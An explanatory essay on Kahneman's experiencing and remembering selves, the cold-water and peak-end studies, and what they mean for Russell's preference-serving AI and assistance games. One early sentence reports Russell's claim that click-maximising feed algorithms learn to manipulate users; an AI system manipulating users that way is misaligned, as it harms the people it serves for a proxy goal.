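# The experiencing self and the remembering self: which one should a preference-serving AI follow?

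## Machines that serve preferences, and people who judge an experience twice

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished between a person's experiencing self and remembering self. As the experiencing self, a person feels each moment and can say how it feels now. As the remembering self, the same person looks back on an episode, judges it as a whole, and relies on that judgement when choosing what to do next. The two judgements can disagree. In one experiment, most people chose to repeat the longer of two painful trials, apparently because it had left the milder memory.

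The disagreement matters for artificial intelligence because Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed building machines whose only goal is to bring about what people prefer. Someone who judges an experience one way while it is happening and the opposite way afterwards gives such a machine conflicting evidence of what they prefer. Russell discusses this conflict in his book *Human Compatible* (2019).

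### Three principles and a game

Most AI systems pursue an objective that their designers fix in advance. A route planner minimises a cost such as travel time; a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, maximises a numerical reward. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, argues that this approach fails outside the laboratory because people can seldom state what they want completely and correctly. His example is the software that selects posts on social media. Companies set it to maximise clicks or something close to clicks, and Russell holds that it learns to manipulate users into clicking more predictably. He proposes three principles instead:

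1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Both "preferences" and "behaviour" are broad terms here. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, writes of "preferences among lotteries over complete futures". A lottery in this sense is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability, and a complete future is everything that happens from now on. So a preference can concern a person's own feelings, but also her work, her grandchildren or a forest she will never visit. Behaviour includes choices, commands, requests, permissions and inaction.

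Russell and his colleagues turned these principles into a mathematical model, the assistance game, in which a person and a machine both work for the person's payoff. In the basic version, only the person knows that payoff. For example, a machine might run the home of a woman called Ana, who cares about a clean kitchen and a quiet evening. Her payoff might be θc + (1 − θ)q, where c measures cleanliness, q measures quiet, and θ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of cleanliness. Russell uses the same formula for paperclips and staples in slides from the Future of Life Institute (2019). At first the machine treats every value of θ as equally likely. At nine in the evening it starts the dishwasher, and Ana turns it off. She would be unlikely to do that if θ were close to 1, so the machine lowers the probability of the high values and runs the dishwasher in the morning. Ana knows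 that the machine learns from what she does, so she can also teach it, by running the dishwasher at noon while it observes her or by telling it what she wants.

In the model, the machine also has a reason to let Ana interrupt it. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.6 to the nine o'clock wash being worth +4 to her, and 0.4 to its being worth −3. If the machine goes ahead without asking, the expected payoff is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. If it waits for her decision, she allows the wash in the good case and stops it in the bad one, where the payoff is then zero, so the expected payoff rises to 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The gain comes entirely from Ana knowing which case she is in. Russell notes that researchers have extended the game to people who act irrationally and to people who do not know their own preferences. But if a person's verdict depends on when the machine asks, it is unclear which verdict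 is the evidence about her payoff.

### Preferentism and hedonism

Russell's first principle is a form of preferentism, the view that satisfying a person's preferences is what is good for them, or what a machine should do for them. Hedonism, an older rival, holds that only pleasure and pain count. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham called them our "sovereign masters" in 1789.

The two views often recommend the same thing, since people mostly want to feel good. They differ when someone wants something that will not feel good. Suppose Ana wants to run a marathon and expects to hate most of the training. A hedonist would weigh the pain against the pleasure of having finished, and advise her not to run if the pain was greater. A preferentist would say the machine should help her train if she prefers the future in which she runs, pain included. Pleasure still matters to a preferentist, but only because,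 and to the extent that, people want it.

Economists have similarly changed the meaning of "utility", from pleasure and pain in Bentham's work to the weight an outcome has in a person's decisions, which they infer from choices. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) identifies two standard arguments for dropping the older meaning. The first is that nobody can observe or measure another person's pleasure. The second is that nobody needs to, because rational people who want pleasure will choose whatever gives them the most of it. The paper rejects both. Testing the second requires measuring how an experience felt separately from whether the person would choose it again, which requires more than one kind of utility.

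### The ruined symphony

In *The riddle of experience vs. memory*, Kahneman (2010) tells of a man who listened to a recording of a symphony and heard twenty minutes of glorious music before a dreadful screech at the end. The man said the screech had ruined the whole experience. Kahneman argues that it had ruined only the memory, since the man had still had his twenty minutes of music. Kahneman and Riis (2005) give an earlier version of the story in *Living, and thinking about it*, where the music lasts half an hour and the fault is a scratch on the disc. They call the belief that a past experience can be ruined "a compelling cognitive illusion".

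A doctor who presses on a patient's stomach and asks whether it hurts now is questioning the experiencing self, while a doctor who asks how the patient has been feeling lately is questioning the remembering self. These examples are Kahneman's, and they help show that the "selves" are two perspectives from which one person can judge an experience.

The experiencing and remembering selves are distinct from Kahneman's two systems of thought, though the two pairs are easy to confuse. System 1 is automatic, intuitive thinking, and System 2 is slow, effortful thinking. In the introduction to *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman lists the selves and the systems as separate distinctions, and the experiencing self should not be equated with System 1 or the remembering self with System 2. Both systems contribute to a retrospective judgment. According to LitCharts' study guide to the book, Kahneman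 concludes that the remembering self is a construction of System 2, but that two of its characteristic habits originate in System 1: judging an episode by its most intense moment and its end (the peak-end rule), and giving little or no weight to how long it lasted (duration neglect).

### Five kinds of utility

Ana's household machine can measure her experience of the symphony in numbers. On Monday it plays her a half-hour recording with a screech in the last minute. On Tuesday it plays half an hour of pleasant background music. She rates each minute from −10 to 10 as it passes, and the next morning she rates the whole evening on the same scale. On Wednesday she tells the machine which programme she would like again. The figures below are invented, but the five concepts come from Kahneman and colleagues.

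| Kind of utility | What it is | Monday: symphony with a screech | Tuesday: background music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | How good or bad the person expects an outcome to feel | 4 a minute | 4 a minute |
| Instant | How good or bad a moment feels, as reported or measured at that moment | 6 for 29 minutes, then −8 | 2 throughout |
| Total | Instant utility added up over the whole episode | 166 | 60 |
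| Remembered | The person's overall rating of the episode afterwards | −2 | 2 |
| Decision | The weight of the outcome in the person's choices | Lower | Higher: she asks for this one again |

Unlike the other four, total utility is something Ana never reports and her choices do not reveal. Someone has to calculate it from her ratings of the moments, using a rule for combining them. Simple addition gives 29 × 6 − 8 = 166 for Monday and 30 × 2 = 60 for Tuesday. Monday evening was much better by this measure, but on Wednesday she asks for Tuesday's music.

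Ana might enjoy the symphony less the second time, because she would be waiting for the screech. If dread lowered her rating by three points in each of the 29 good minutes, the repeat would still total 29 × 3 − 8 = 79, against 60 for the background music.

Remembered utility and decision utility usually match, because a person choosing which of two past experiences to repeat has only memories to go on. Experience therefore teaches people to maximise the utility they remember. But the two can differ. Ana could remember Monday as a bad evening and still ask for the symphony because a friend who loves it is coming.

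Predicted utility can also be wrong. Ana expected the two evenings to be equally pleasant, but minute by minute they were far from equal. In two experiments that Kahneman and colleagues cite, participants could not predict whether they would come to like a food (ice cream or low-fat yogurt) or some music more or less after having it repeatedly for a week. Most people also don't know how much familiarity alone increases enjoyment, which makes it harder to decide whether to give a difficult symphony another try.

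The symphony is one man's anecdote, so it can't show how often experienced and remembered verdicts differ, and the laboratory experiments did not test a case quite like it. In the experiments that Kahneman and colleagues review, the episodes were short, the participants were passive, and no episode mixed pleasure with displeasure, so the results leave open how far one dreadful minute can spoil a good half hour. A study of holidays comes closer to ordinary life. Kahneman and Riis report that it found substantial gaps between how much people enjoyed a holiday at the time and how much they recalled enjoying it, and that the recalled enjoyment was what predicted whether they wanted to repeat the holiday.

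### Which verdict, and for what kind of reason?

Before Ana's machine can choose the music for Wednesday evening, it has to determine which of her verdicts to weigh. Russell's third principle does not settle this, because her request on Wednesday, her minute-by-minute ratings and the face she makes at the screech are all behaviour.

The machine also cannot simply take the request at face value. Russell points out that people's actions do not always reflect their preferences. A chess player who makes a losing move did not want to lose, but a machine that assumed he was perfectly rational would conclude that he did. Ana could have made the same request by mistake, because she wants the more enjoyable evening and has misjudged which one it was, or correctly, because she cares about having evenings that are good to look back on.

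The experiencing self can have preferences as well as feelings. Kahneman and Riis suggest asking people during an experience whether they are impatient for it to end or would prefer it to continue. The answer states a preference, and for 29 of the 30 minutes Ana would have preferred the symphony to continue. They admit that the measure is imperfect, since someone may want the present to end only because something better comes next. Still, it means that a preferentist has preferences from both selves to consider.

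The second question is why the machine chooses as it does. A purely preferentist answer relies only on facts about what the person prefers, with no independent judgement of what is good for them. For example, the machine might show Ana the ratings for both evenings side by side, explain that a bad ending tends to worsen the memory of everything before it, and ask which evening she would rather have again. If she picks the symphony, the machine plays it because that is her informed preference, the one she holds when she knows the relevant facts and reasons without error. There is some evidence that people do respond like this. In unpublished experiments that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people who directly compared a longer and a shorter episode of pain almost always chose the one with less total pain, although most had ranked them the other way when judging them one at a time.

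Now suppose the machine plays the symphony because 166 is more than 60 and an evening with more pleasure is better for her. The music is the same, but this answer fails the test. The arithmetic is correct, but the recommendation follows from it only with the added premise that pleasure is what counts. Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge that they need such a premise when they write that their analysis of total utility applies to situations where "a separate value judgment" makes experience a relevant criterion.

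The two answers differ if Ana studies both sets of ratings and still wants the background music. Under the first answer, the machine should then play it. The second answer stays the same because it does not depend on what she wants.

Some reasons are harder to classify. Kahneman and colleagues ask whether preferences that almost completely ignore duration deserve respect, and they reject the usual defence, that people generally know what is good for them. They consider the value of freedom, and the risk that those with coercive power will abuse it, better reasons to leave people alone. That argument is not purely preferentist either, since the value of freedom is not a fact about what Ana prefers. It would be if the reason were that Ana would rather choose her own music, even badly, than have a machine correct her.

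Appealing to informed preference can also bring in a judgement about what is good for Ana, because someone has to decide which facts are relevant and what counts as an error of reasoning. If the machine counted every departure from the larger total as an error, its "informed" Ana would be a hedonist whatever the real Ana valued.

An answer can pass the test and still be wrong, and a hedonist will see no merit in passing it. The test matters for Russell's machine because the first principle gives the machine no objective except human preferences. If the only good reason for favoring one of Ana's verdicts is that pleasure, or a good memory, is better for her whatever she prefers, then the machine needs a second objective, and somebody other than Ana has to supply it.

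## People who chose the longer pain: the cold-water experiment

The ruined symphony is a story about one listener. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) looked for a similar conflict in a controlled experiment with 32 male students at the University of California, using a tub of cold water.

Each student did two trials, with a seven-minute break between them. In the short trial he kept one hand in 14°C water, which is moderately painful, for 60 seconds. In the long trial he kept the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then left it there for another 30 while hidden pumps slowly warmed the water to about 15°C. The warmer water still hurt, but for most students it hurt distinctly less. Half of the students had the short trial first. The experimenter told them that the study was about differences between the two hands, and gave no hint that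 the trials would differ in any other way. During each trial the student turned a dial to rate his discomfort from moment to moment on a scale from 0 to 14.

The students all expected a third trial, and before it the experimenter asked which of the first two they wanted to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 (69%) chose the long trial, although it contained all the pain of the short one plus half a minute more. Anyone trying to minimise pain should have chosen the short one.

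Their choices depended on how much the warmer water had helped. For 21 students the discomfort reading fell by two points or more in the last 30 seconds, and 17 of them chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief, and only five of them chose it. Kahneman and colleagues also repeated the experiment without the dial, in case constant reporting had drawn attention to the worst and last moments, and 24 of the 37 new participants (65%) chose the long trial. Across both experiments, 46 of 69 people (two thirds) chose it, though with so few participants the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 78%.

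### The peak-end rule

The peak-end rule, mentioned earlier as one of the remembering self's habits, explains this pattern. If P is the discomfort at the worst moment of an episode and E is the discomfort at the end, the rule is:

remembered pain ≈ (P + E) / 2

Among the 21 students who felt clear relief, the average reading in the long trial was 8.5 at 60 seconds and 4.4 at 90 seconds. The first minute felt much the same in both trials, so 8.5 can serve as the worst moment of each and as the last moment of the short one. The scores are then:

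- Short trial: (8.5 + 8.5) / 2 = 8.5
- Long trial: (8.5 + 4.4) / 2 = 6.45

The score falls by about two points although the student has suffered more. If his discomfort fell in a straight line from 8.5 to 4.4 over the extra 30 seconds, it averaged 6.45, which adds 6.45 × 30 ≈ 194 points of pain, where one point is one second at level 1. The score also falls while total pain rises whenever the added stretch is painful but ends more mildly than the original episode did. If the pain at the end falls from E to E′ and the peak is unchanged, the score drops by (E − E′) / 2, however long the added stretch lasts.

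For the 11 students who felt little relief, the worst and last moments were about equally bad in both trials, so the rule gives the trials nearly the same score. These students did split almost evenly between them.

The formula leaves out length, in keeping with duration neglect. *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) claims only that length has little or no independent effect. Length can still have an indirect effect, because a long pain can get worse as it goes on and so raise the peak or the end.

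Forgetting which trial was longer does not fully explain the students' choices. After choosing, 17 of the 32 correctly identified the longer trial, nine saw no difference and six thought it had been shorter. Their choices were almost unrelated to these answers (a correlation of 0.16) but closely related to which trial they thought had caused less discomfort overall (0.80). On average, they wrongly thought that the long trial had caused less discomfort and had been less cold at its worst. Some students may have adjusted their answers to fit their choice, but one, after comparing the lengths, muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

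### Films and sounds

The novelist Milan Kundera wrote that "memory does not make films, it makes photographs". Fredrickson and Kahneman use his image to contrast two theories of how people judge past experiences. In one, memory works like a film, and people add up the feeling in every part, so a longer pain counts for more. In the other, people average the feelings in a few photographs, and the length of the pain has no effect on their judgment.

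In an experiment to compare the theories, 32 students watched film clips without a plot, such as an amputation or penguins diving off a glacier. Each of the 12 test clips had a long version and a short version made from roughly the first third of the long one, and each student saw one version of each clip. The pleasant clips averaged 37 seconds in the short version and 111 seconds in the long one. On a scale from 0 to 100, students rated their overall pleasure at about 50 for the short versions and 53 for the long ones.

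Boredom could explain part of this. By the end of the long clip of a puppy playing with a flower, the average feeling had slipped just below neutral. But the students had reported their feelings continuously, so the researchers could separate the effect of length from that of changing feelings. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and colleagues report that the average of peak and end correlated at 0.77 with the later ratings of pleasant films and at 0.69 with those of unpleasant ones. Once they controlled for peak and end, the correlations between length and rating were 0.06 and −0.02. A second experiment, in which 96 people ranked the clips, gave very similar results.

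Charles Schreiber and Kahneman also tested actual choices with unpleasant sounds. One pair consisted of ten seconds of noise at 78 decibels, and the same ten seconds followed by four more at 66 decibels. When asked which they would rather hear again, participants tended to choose the longer sound, and they kept doing so over ten decisions. The second sound immediately followed the first, so the preference does not depend on several minutes of forgetting.

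In the sound experiments, participants rated longer sounds as worse than shorter ones, but extra seconds worsened their ratings by about the same amount whether the sound was loud or soft. If they had been adding up the unpleasantness, extra seconds of a loud sound would have worsened their ratings much more than extra seconds of a soft one.

### How far the effect holds

Ariely and Loewenstein (2000), in *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?*, argue that choosing the longer pain does not prove that people ignore its length. Consider two series of discomfort ratings taken every five minutes, 2-5-8 and 2-5-8-4. Carol Varey and Kahneman had found that people judge the second series less bad, although it is the first with five minutes of discomfort added. Now imagine someone who adds up all the discomfort and also cares about whether things were getting worse or better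 at the end. He scores each series as its sum plus its final change:

- 2-5-8: 15 + 3 = 18
- 2-5-8-4: 19 − 4 = 15

A person can count every moment and still prefer the longer series because the improvement at the end outweighs the extra pain. Ariely and Loewenstein conclude that the students in the cold-water experiment might have cared about length but cared more about ending well.

They also question what ratings measure. When a friend asks how your trip to the Grand Canyon was, she wants to know how good the place is, and she can decide for herself how long to stay. The most useful rating would therefore leave out the length of your visit. People may leave length out of their ratings for this reason but still consider it when making decisions.

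To test this, Ariely and Loewenstein played participants annoying sounds that lasted 10, 15 or 22.5 seconds and varied in loudness. Some participants rated each sound by itself. Others named the payment they would want to hear the sound again, rated it against a standard sound, or chose between the two. The table gives a standardised regression coefficient for each feature, where a larger number means a stronger influence on participants' judgements.

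| Task | Peak | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each sound by itself | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Name a payment for hearing it again | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Rate it against a standard sound | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Choose between it and the standard | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Length mattered least when people rated sounds one at a time, as they had in most earlier studies. In the other three tasks, length had roughly as much influence as the peak and the end.

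Kahneman objected that participants who hear the same sounds at three different lengths in one session will notice length, whereas in everyday life people usually judge one event at a time. Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein set out their differences in *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"* (2000). They still disagreed about whether anyone had shown complete duration neglect in choices. But they agreed that the cold-water result does not by itself establish duration neglect, and that people do take length into account when something draws their attention to it.

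Later evidence supports duration neglect in ratings more firmly than it supports a special role for the peak and the end. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All’s well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 effect sizes from research on the peak-end rule. Peak-end scores had a correlation of 0.58 with later ratings (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), and length had essentially no effect. However, the plain average of all the moments predicted the ratings about as well as the peak and the end. A plain average also ignores length, and adding pain can lower it, as when it falls from 5 for the series 2-5-8 to 4.75 for 2-5-8-4. So it is safer to conclude that people average their experiences instead of adding them up than to say which moments go into the average.

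The evidence for pleasant experiences is mixed. An earlier study found that children were less satisfied with a chocolate bar followed by bubblegum than with the chocolate bar alone. Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, tried to reproduce this in three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97. In the first, people who received a Mars bar rated their satisfaction at 5.72 out of 7, and those who received a Mars bar and then a less desirable lollipop rated theirs at 5.76. The other two experiments found no peak-end effect either. Receiving a sweet takes almost no time, though, so this is a poor test of how people remember a pleasant afternoon. Mah and Bernstein also review studies of longer pleasures, which found the effect in memories of music but little or no sign of it in memories of holidays and meals.

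It is also hard to decide what counts as the end of a long episode. A job or a friendship may go on for years without a moment that feels like its end. In an experiment that Fredrickson and Kahneman describe, people talked with a new acquaintance in three half-hour sessions. Those who believed they would not meet again judged the whole relationship largely by how they had felt in the last session. The last session had no such influence on those who expected to continue on another day.

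The meaning of an event can also matter more than its intensity. Ariely and colleagues give the example of someone who remembers a holiday as the trip on which he proposed to his wife. They suggest that for labour pain and commuting, length may be what people remember. The cold-water result is therefore good evidence about short, unpleasant episodes with a clear end, but it gives an AI little basis for applying the peak-end formula to Ana's whole year.

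### Three machines and the third trial

Suppose one of the students, Ben, has readings that match the averages above and has asked to repeat the long trial. A machine has to run his third trial.

If the machine follows Ben's choice, it gives him 90 seconds. This respects what he asked for, but the machine might wrongly infer that he values the extra half minute of milder pain, and start adding it to his other unpleasant experiences. His behaviour in the tub is evidence against that inference, since Kahneman and colleagues report that all the participants took their hands out as soon as they could.

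A machine that adds up pain gives him the 60-second trial, which spares him about 194 points of pain. Justifying this choice requires a rule for combining moments, which Kahneman and colleagues derive from axioms. It also requires the premise, as with Ana's symphony, that the total is what counts.

The third machine follows his informed preference. It plots his discomfort in both trials on one chart, points out that the curves are nearly identical for the first minute, and asks him again. Most people in his position would probably change their minds. In unpublished experiments by Kahneman and colleagues, almost everyone who compared two such profiles picked the short one. The comparison shows that the short trial is at least as good at every moment and better in the last 30 seconds, when the hand is already out of the water.

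The comparison also gives the machine information that Ben's original choice could not. Like Ana, he may have misjudged which experience was better, or he may want the better memory. Either motive would lead him to choose the long trial from memory. If each did so with probability 0.8, the machine would learn nothing from that choice about which motive he had. Suppose the machine starts by treating the motives as equally likely, and that with the curves in front of him Ben would pick the short trial with probability 0.95 if he wants less pain and 0.2 if he wants the milder memory. If he picks the short trial, the probability that he wants less pain rises from 0.5 to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.2) ≈ 0.83. These numbers are invented, but the machine would learn something whenever the two motives predict different answers.

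### Why a preferentist can call the choice a mistake

If Ben switches to the short trial, a preferentist can say that his first choice was a mistake by his own standard, without claiming that pain is bad for him regardless of what he wants. He wanted the trial that hurt less and wrongly believed that it was the long one, like someone who wants to go to Leeds and boards the train to York by mistake.

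Kahneman and colleagues also call the choice a mistake, but for a different reason. They hold that adding moments of pain to the end of an episode can only make it worse, a principle they call temporal monotonicity. The students' choice violated this principle, and nothing in their comments suggested that they saw an advantage worth the extra pain. A preferentist can use the comments as evidence but doesn't need the principle unless the students themselves accept it.

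The evidence for the argument from informed preference is incomplete. The people who picked the short profile were looking at hypothetical pain, and Kahneman and colleagues say only that the choice was almost invariable, without giving figures. The cold-water experiment came close to a better test. After choosing, the students graphed their discomfort over time in both trials, but the experimenter then ended the session without asking them to choose again.

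It's also debatable which choice is better informed. Kahneman and colleagues point out that people usually regard experience as a better source of knowledge than a description. The students had felt both trials, and most preferred the longer one, while someone looking at two curves has felt neither. But experience had left the students with false beliefs about which trial was colder and which hurt more overall. Ben can have both kinds of knowledge, because he has felt the trials and can then look at the record.

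Ariely and Loewenstein's work suggests another objection, which is that the chart could introduce its own bias while correcting the bias of memory. They expect people to give length too little weight in some situations and too much in others. A side-by-side comparison makes people give more weight to whatever is easy to compare, and length is very easy to compare on a chart. The bias would be a serious problem if Ben had to trade length against something else, such as the intensity of the pain. It matters less in the cold-water case, because the long trial's extra pain brings only a gentler finish and a better memory.

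### If Ben still wants the longer trial

Some people might understand both curves and still ask for the longer trial. Ariely and Loewenstein give a reason that a hedonist could accept: people suffer from dread and memories as well as from the event itself, so a milder memory can be worth some extra pain. If remembering the short trial would hurt Ben one point more than remembering the long one, for a total of 200 seconds over the following years, the long trial would cause him less pain overall. A machine that adds up pain, including the pain of remembering, would then have to give him the 90-second trial too. Kahneman and colleagues think the students simply chose the memory they disliked less, without reasoning like this.

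Ben might also care about how an episode unfolds. Most people would rather have four dental treatments with pain levels of 5, 4, 3 and 2 than the same treatments in the opposite order. Ariely and Loewenstein report that people often keep such preferences for improvement even after someone explains the logic of adding up the parts. The two researchers think this should make others in their field "wary of labeling their preference a bias". Preferring the improving order of dental treatments is easier to defend than preferring the long trial, because both orders contain the same amount of pain.

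If Ben persists for either reason, a purely preferentist machine should run the long trial, just as it would play Ana her background music. It can check that he has read the chart correctly, but if he has, it has no grounds for calling his choice a mistake.

Ben's preference may change again once his hand is in the water. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that a student who had chosen the long trial would keep his hand in the slowly warming water if someone offered him a dry towel after 60 seconds. They did not test this, but if they are right, Ben will want the pain to stop while he is still feeling it, which is called a concurrent preference. The chart can correct his memory of the earlier trials, but it doesn't settle whether the machine should hand him the towel when he asks for it or hold him to the 90 seconds he chose beforehand.

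## Russell's reply: no law says preferences must add up moments

Russell answers the cold-water experiment on pages 238 to 240 of *Human Compatible*, under the heading "Experience and memory". He argues that a person need not want the experience whose moments add up to the best total, so a machine should not overrule her by adding them up. This is a good reply to a hedonist, but it helps less with Ben, who had some of the facts wrong and may want one thing before the trial and another during it. Russell helps more with those problems elsewhere in the book, where he explains what he means by a preference and what a machine should do when preferences change.

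### A principle that assumes one self

The principle under threat is preference autonomy, which Russell adopts from the economist John Harsanyi on page 220. Harsanyi wrote that in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Russell considers this roughly consistent with his own first principle, and adds that AI researchers should not decide what people's preferences ought to be. But Harsanyi allowed that people have short-term desires that contradict their "deeper preferences", and he proposed to ignore the preferences of those who actively want others to be worse off.

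Some philosophers reject the principle outright. In *Individual preferences and social justice*, Álvaro de Vita argues that we need a non-subjective basis for comparing how well people's lives go. Kahneman's challenge is a bigger problem for Russell because it should worry even people who accept the principle. If each person has two selves whose preferences conflict, "his own preferences" no longer refers to a single set.

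Russell introduces the experiencing self through the hedonimeter, an instrument imagined by the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth that would record a person's pleasure continuously. A hedonic utilitarian values any experience, from an ice cream to a whole life, by adding up the readings. Russell then describes the cold-water experiment and explains its result by the peak-end rule. He slightly overstates the result, writing that the great majority chose the longer trial when about two thirds did.

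Russell observes that Kahneman seems to be of two minds about the finding. Kahneman writes that the remembering self "simply made a mistake" because its memory is faulty and incomplete, but also that "a theory of well-being that ignores what people want cannot be sustained".

Russell supports the second thought with an example. Harriet, who owns a household robot called Robbie, has tried Pepsi and Coke and strongly prefers Pepsi. Russell argues that it would be absurd to force her to drink Coke because secret hedonimeter readings gave Coke a higher total.

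It would be absurd, but much of that comes from the force and the secrecy. Robbie could instead show Harriet the readings and let her choose again, as Ana's machine could do with her two evenings. The example is a strong argument against overruling Harriet, but not against showing her the readings.

### Two sequences of feelings

Russell states his main point at the foot of page 239: no law requires preferences between experiences to follow the sum of how their moments feel. He imagines Harriet choosing between two sequences of hedonic values, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 and 0, 0, 40, 0, 0. She might simply prefer the second, he says, and mathematics cannot force her to go by the sum instead of, for example, the maximum. Four possible rules give these scores:

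| Rule | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 40, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 50 | 40 |
| Average of all moments | 10 | 8 |
| Maximum | 10 | 40 |
| Average of peak and end | 10 | 20 |

Someone who judges experiences by the peak-end rule would therefore agree with Harriet, and someone who adds up pleasure would not. Russell offers her preference as a possibility and cites no experiment in which people choose this way.

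If adding is optional, it is worth knowing why the standard models do it. In a note, Russell traces the practice to the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1937 proposed it as a mathematically convenient hypothesis. In symbols, the utility of a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on is:

U = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning systems commonly maximise a quantity of this form. Russell notes that if you apply the formula naively, it seldom matches how people value present and future rewards.

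Theorists later found assumptions under which adding up moments is rational. The important one is stationarity, which Russell explains on page 24. Suppose two futures begin with the same event and you prefer the first. Stationarity requires you to go on preferring it after that event has happened. Russell points out that this harmless-sounding assumption forces utility to be a sum of rewards, possibly discounted. He denies that a rational agent has to satisfy stationarity.

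Under the peak-end rule, a person's preferences can reverse even when nothing unexpected happens. Harriet faces three minutes of dental treatment, and the first minute is painful at level 9 whatever she chooses. In the next two minutes, treatment A causes pain of 6 and then 2, while treatment B causes pain of 3 throughout. Judged as a whole, A has a pain score of (9 + 2) / 2 = 5.5 and B has (9 + 3) / 2 = 6, so she picks A. If she judges only what is left after the first minute, A scores (6 + 2) / 2 = 4 and B scores (3 + 3) / 2 = 3, so she wants to switch to B.

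Russell's pair of sequences is a weaker counterexample to adding than it looks. Perhaps Harriet values each moment in proportion to the square of its intensity. Then the first sequence is worth 5 × 10² = 500 to her and the second 40² = 1,600, and she is still adding. A hedonist could object that on a proper scale of pleasure, 40 already means four times as good as 10, so squaring counts the intensity twice, but Harriet need not share the hedonist's view of how much intense pleasure is worth.

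A better example for Russell would have been the common preference for dental treatments whose pain falls from level 5 to level 2 over the reverse order. An undiscounted sum of the separate moments can't explain this preference, because both orders contain the same moments. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the total pain is about 12.5 in the improving order and 11.6 in the worsening one, so the order that most people dislike scores better.

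### Writing the peak-end score as a sum

A short calculation, which extends Russell's argument but is not part of it, shows that it is wrong to conclude that the experiencing self fits the standard mathematics and the remembering self does not.

In these models a "state" can contain anything that bears on what happens next or what it is worth. So let the state include two extra numbers, the highest feeling so far (m) and the latest feeling (h), both starting at zero. Now define the reward at each step as the amount by which the peak-end score has just changed:

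rₜ = ½(mₜ − mₜ₋₁) + ½(hₜ − hₜ₋₁)

For Harriet's second sequence this gives:

| Moment | Feeling | Highest so far | Peak-end score so far | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 0 | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| 5 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

The rewards add up to 20, the peak-end score. For the first sequence they are 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which add up to 10. The rewards add up to the final score for any sequence of pleasures, as long as later rewards are not discounted, because each reward is the change in the score at that step.

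The extra numbers also prevent Harriet's change of mind at the dentist. If Robbie's record still includes the 9 after the first minute, the two treatments' scores stay at 5.5 and 6, so she has no reason to switch.

So an ordinary reward-maximising machine can serve either self. The disagreement is over what a reward may depend on. A machine whose reward depends only on how the present moment feels will add up pleasure. Letting the reward also depend on what came before allows the machine to pursue a good memory. In the fourth moment in the table, Harriet feels neither good nor bad, yet the machine records a loss of 20. A hedonist will object that this number doesn't measure anything that happened to her. He may be right, but his objection relies on a view about what is good for her, which the algebra does not provide.

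### Could the students still have been wrong?

Russell's point that people may prefer any sequence does not settle whether the students in the cold-water experiment chose badly. Harriet's choice between the two sequences involves giving up 10 points at each of four moments to gain 30 at one. The students who chose the longer trial endured extra pain and got only a gentler ending and a milder memory in return.

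The rule of going by the maximum, which Russell mentions, also avoids a fault of the peak-end rule, under which adding a pleasant moment can lower an episode's score. An episode that consists of a single moment at 40 has a peak-end score of 40, but adding a moment at 10 to the end lowers the score to 25. A person who followed the peak-end rule would therefore sometimes turn down an extra pleasure because it spoiled the episode. A person who went by the maximum would never do so, because an added moment can't lower the maximum.

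Still, no mathematical law forbids caring about endings that much. If Ben understands the two trials and prefers the one with the gentler ending, Russell's argument applies to his preference as much as to Harriet's.

In the passage Russell quotes, Kahneman called the choice a mistake and attributed it to a bad memory. The students were, on average, wrong about which trial had hurt more, and Russell's reply cannot change that. It refutes the argument that a student chose wrongly because the total pain was greater, but not the argument that he chose what he did not want.

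Russell's discussion of the durian could help him deal with this, though he does not use it in the passage on the two selves. Some people adore the fruit and others compare it to sewage (pages 236 and 237). Russell has avoided trying it and does not know whether he would like it, yet he thinks there is already a fact about whether he would. People can be wrong about such facts. Harriet might avoid durian for years, until someone slips a little into her fruit salad and she finds it sublime. Russell concludes that choices give indirect evidence of a person's underlying preferences but do not constitute them. He suggests that a "suitably tactful" Robbie could alert Harriet when she may be mistaken. Showing Ben the chart of his two trials seems to be the kind of tact he has in mind.

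In an interview on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell partly answers the question of how far a machine should trust what Ben picks once he has seen the chart. He proposes an assumption of minimal rationality, which is that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. Someone who takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal prefers the money, and it would be unreasonable to suppose that he wants the coal and keeps taking the money by mistake. A machine can begin with easy choices like this one and work from there to harder ones.

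Russell also says it is logically possible that the chess champion Garry Kasparov wanted to lose every game but was so irrational that he kept playing the best moves. But if a player resigned every time he had an obvious win, Russell says, it would be meaningless to claim that he wanted to win. Ben's options are more obvious to him when he compares two clear curves than when he chooses from memory, so the choice between curves deserves more weight. If he looked at the curves and asked for the longer trial every time, nobody could still claim that he only wanted less pain.

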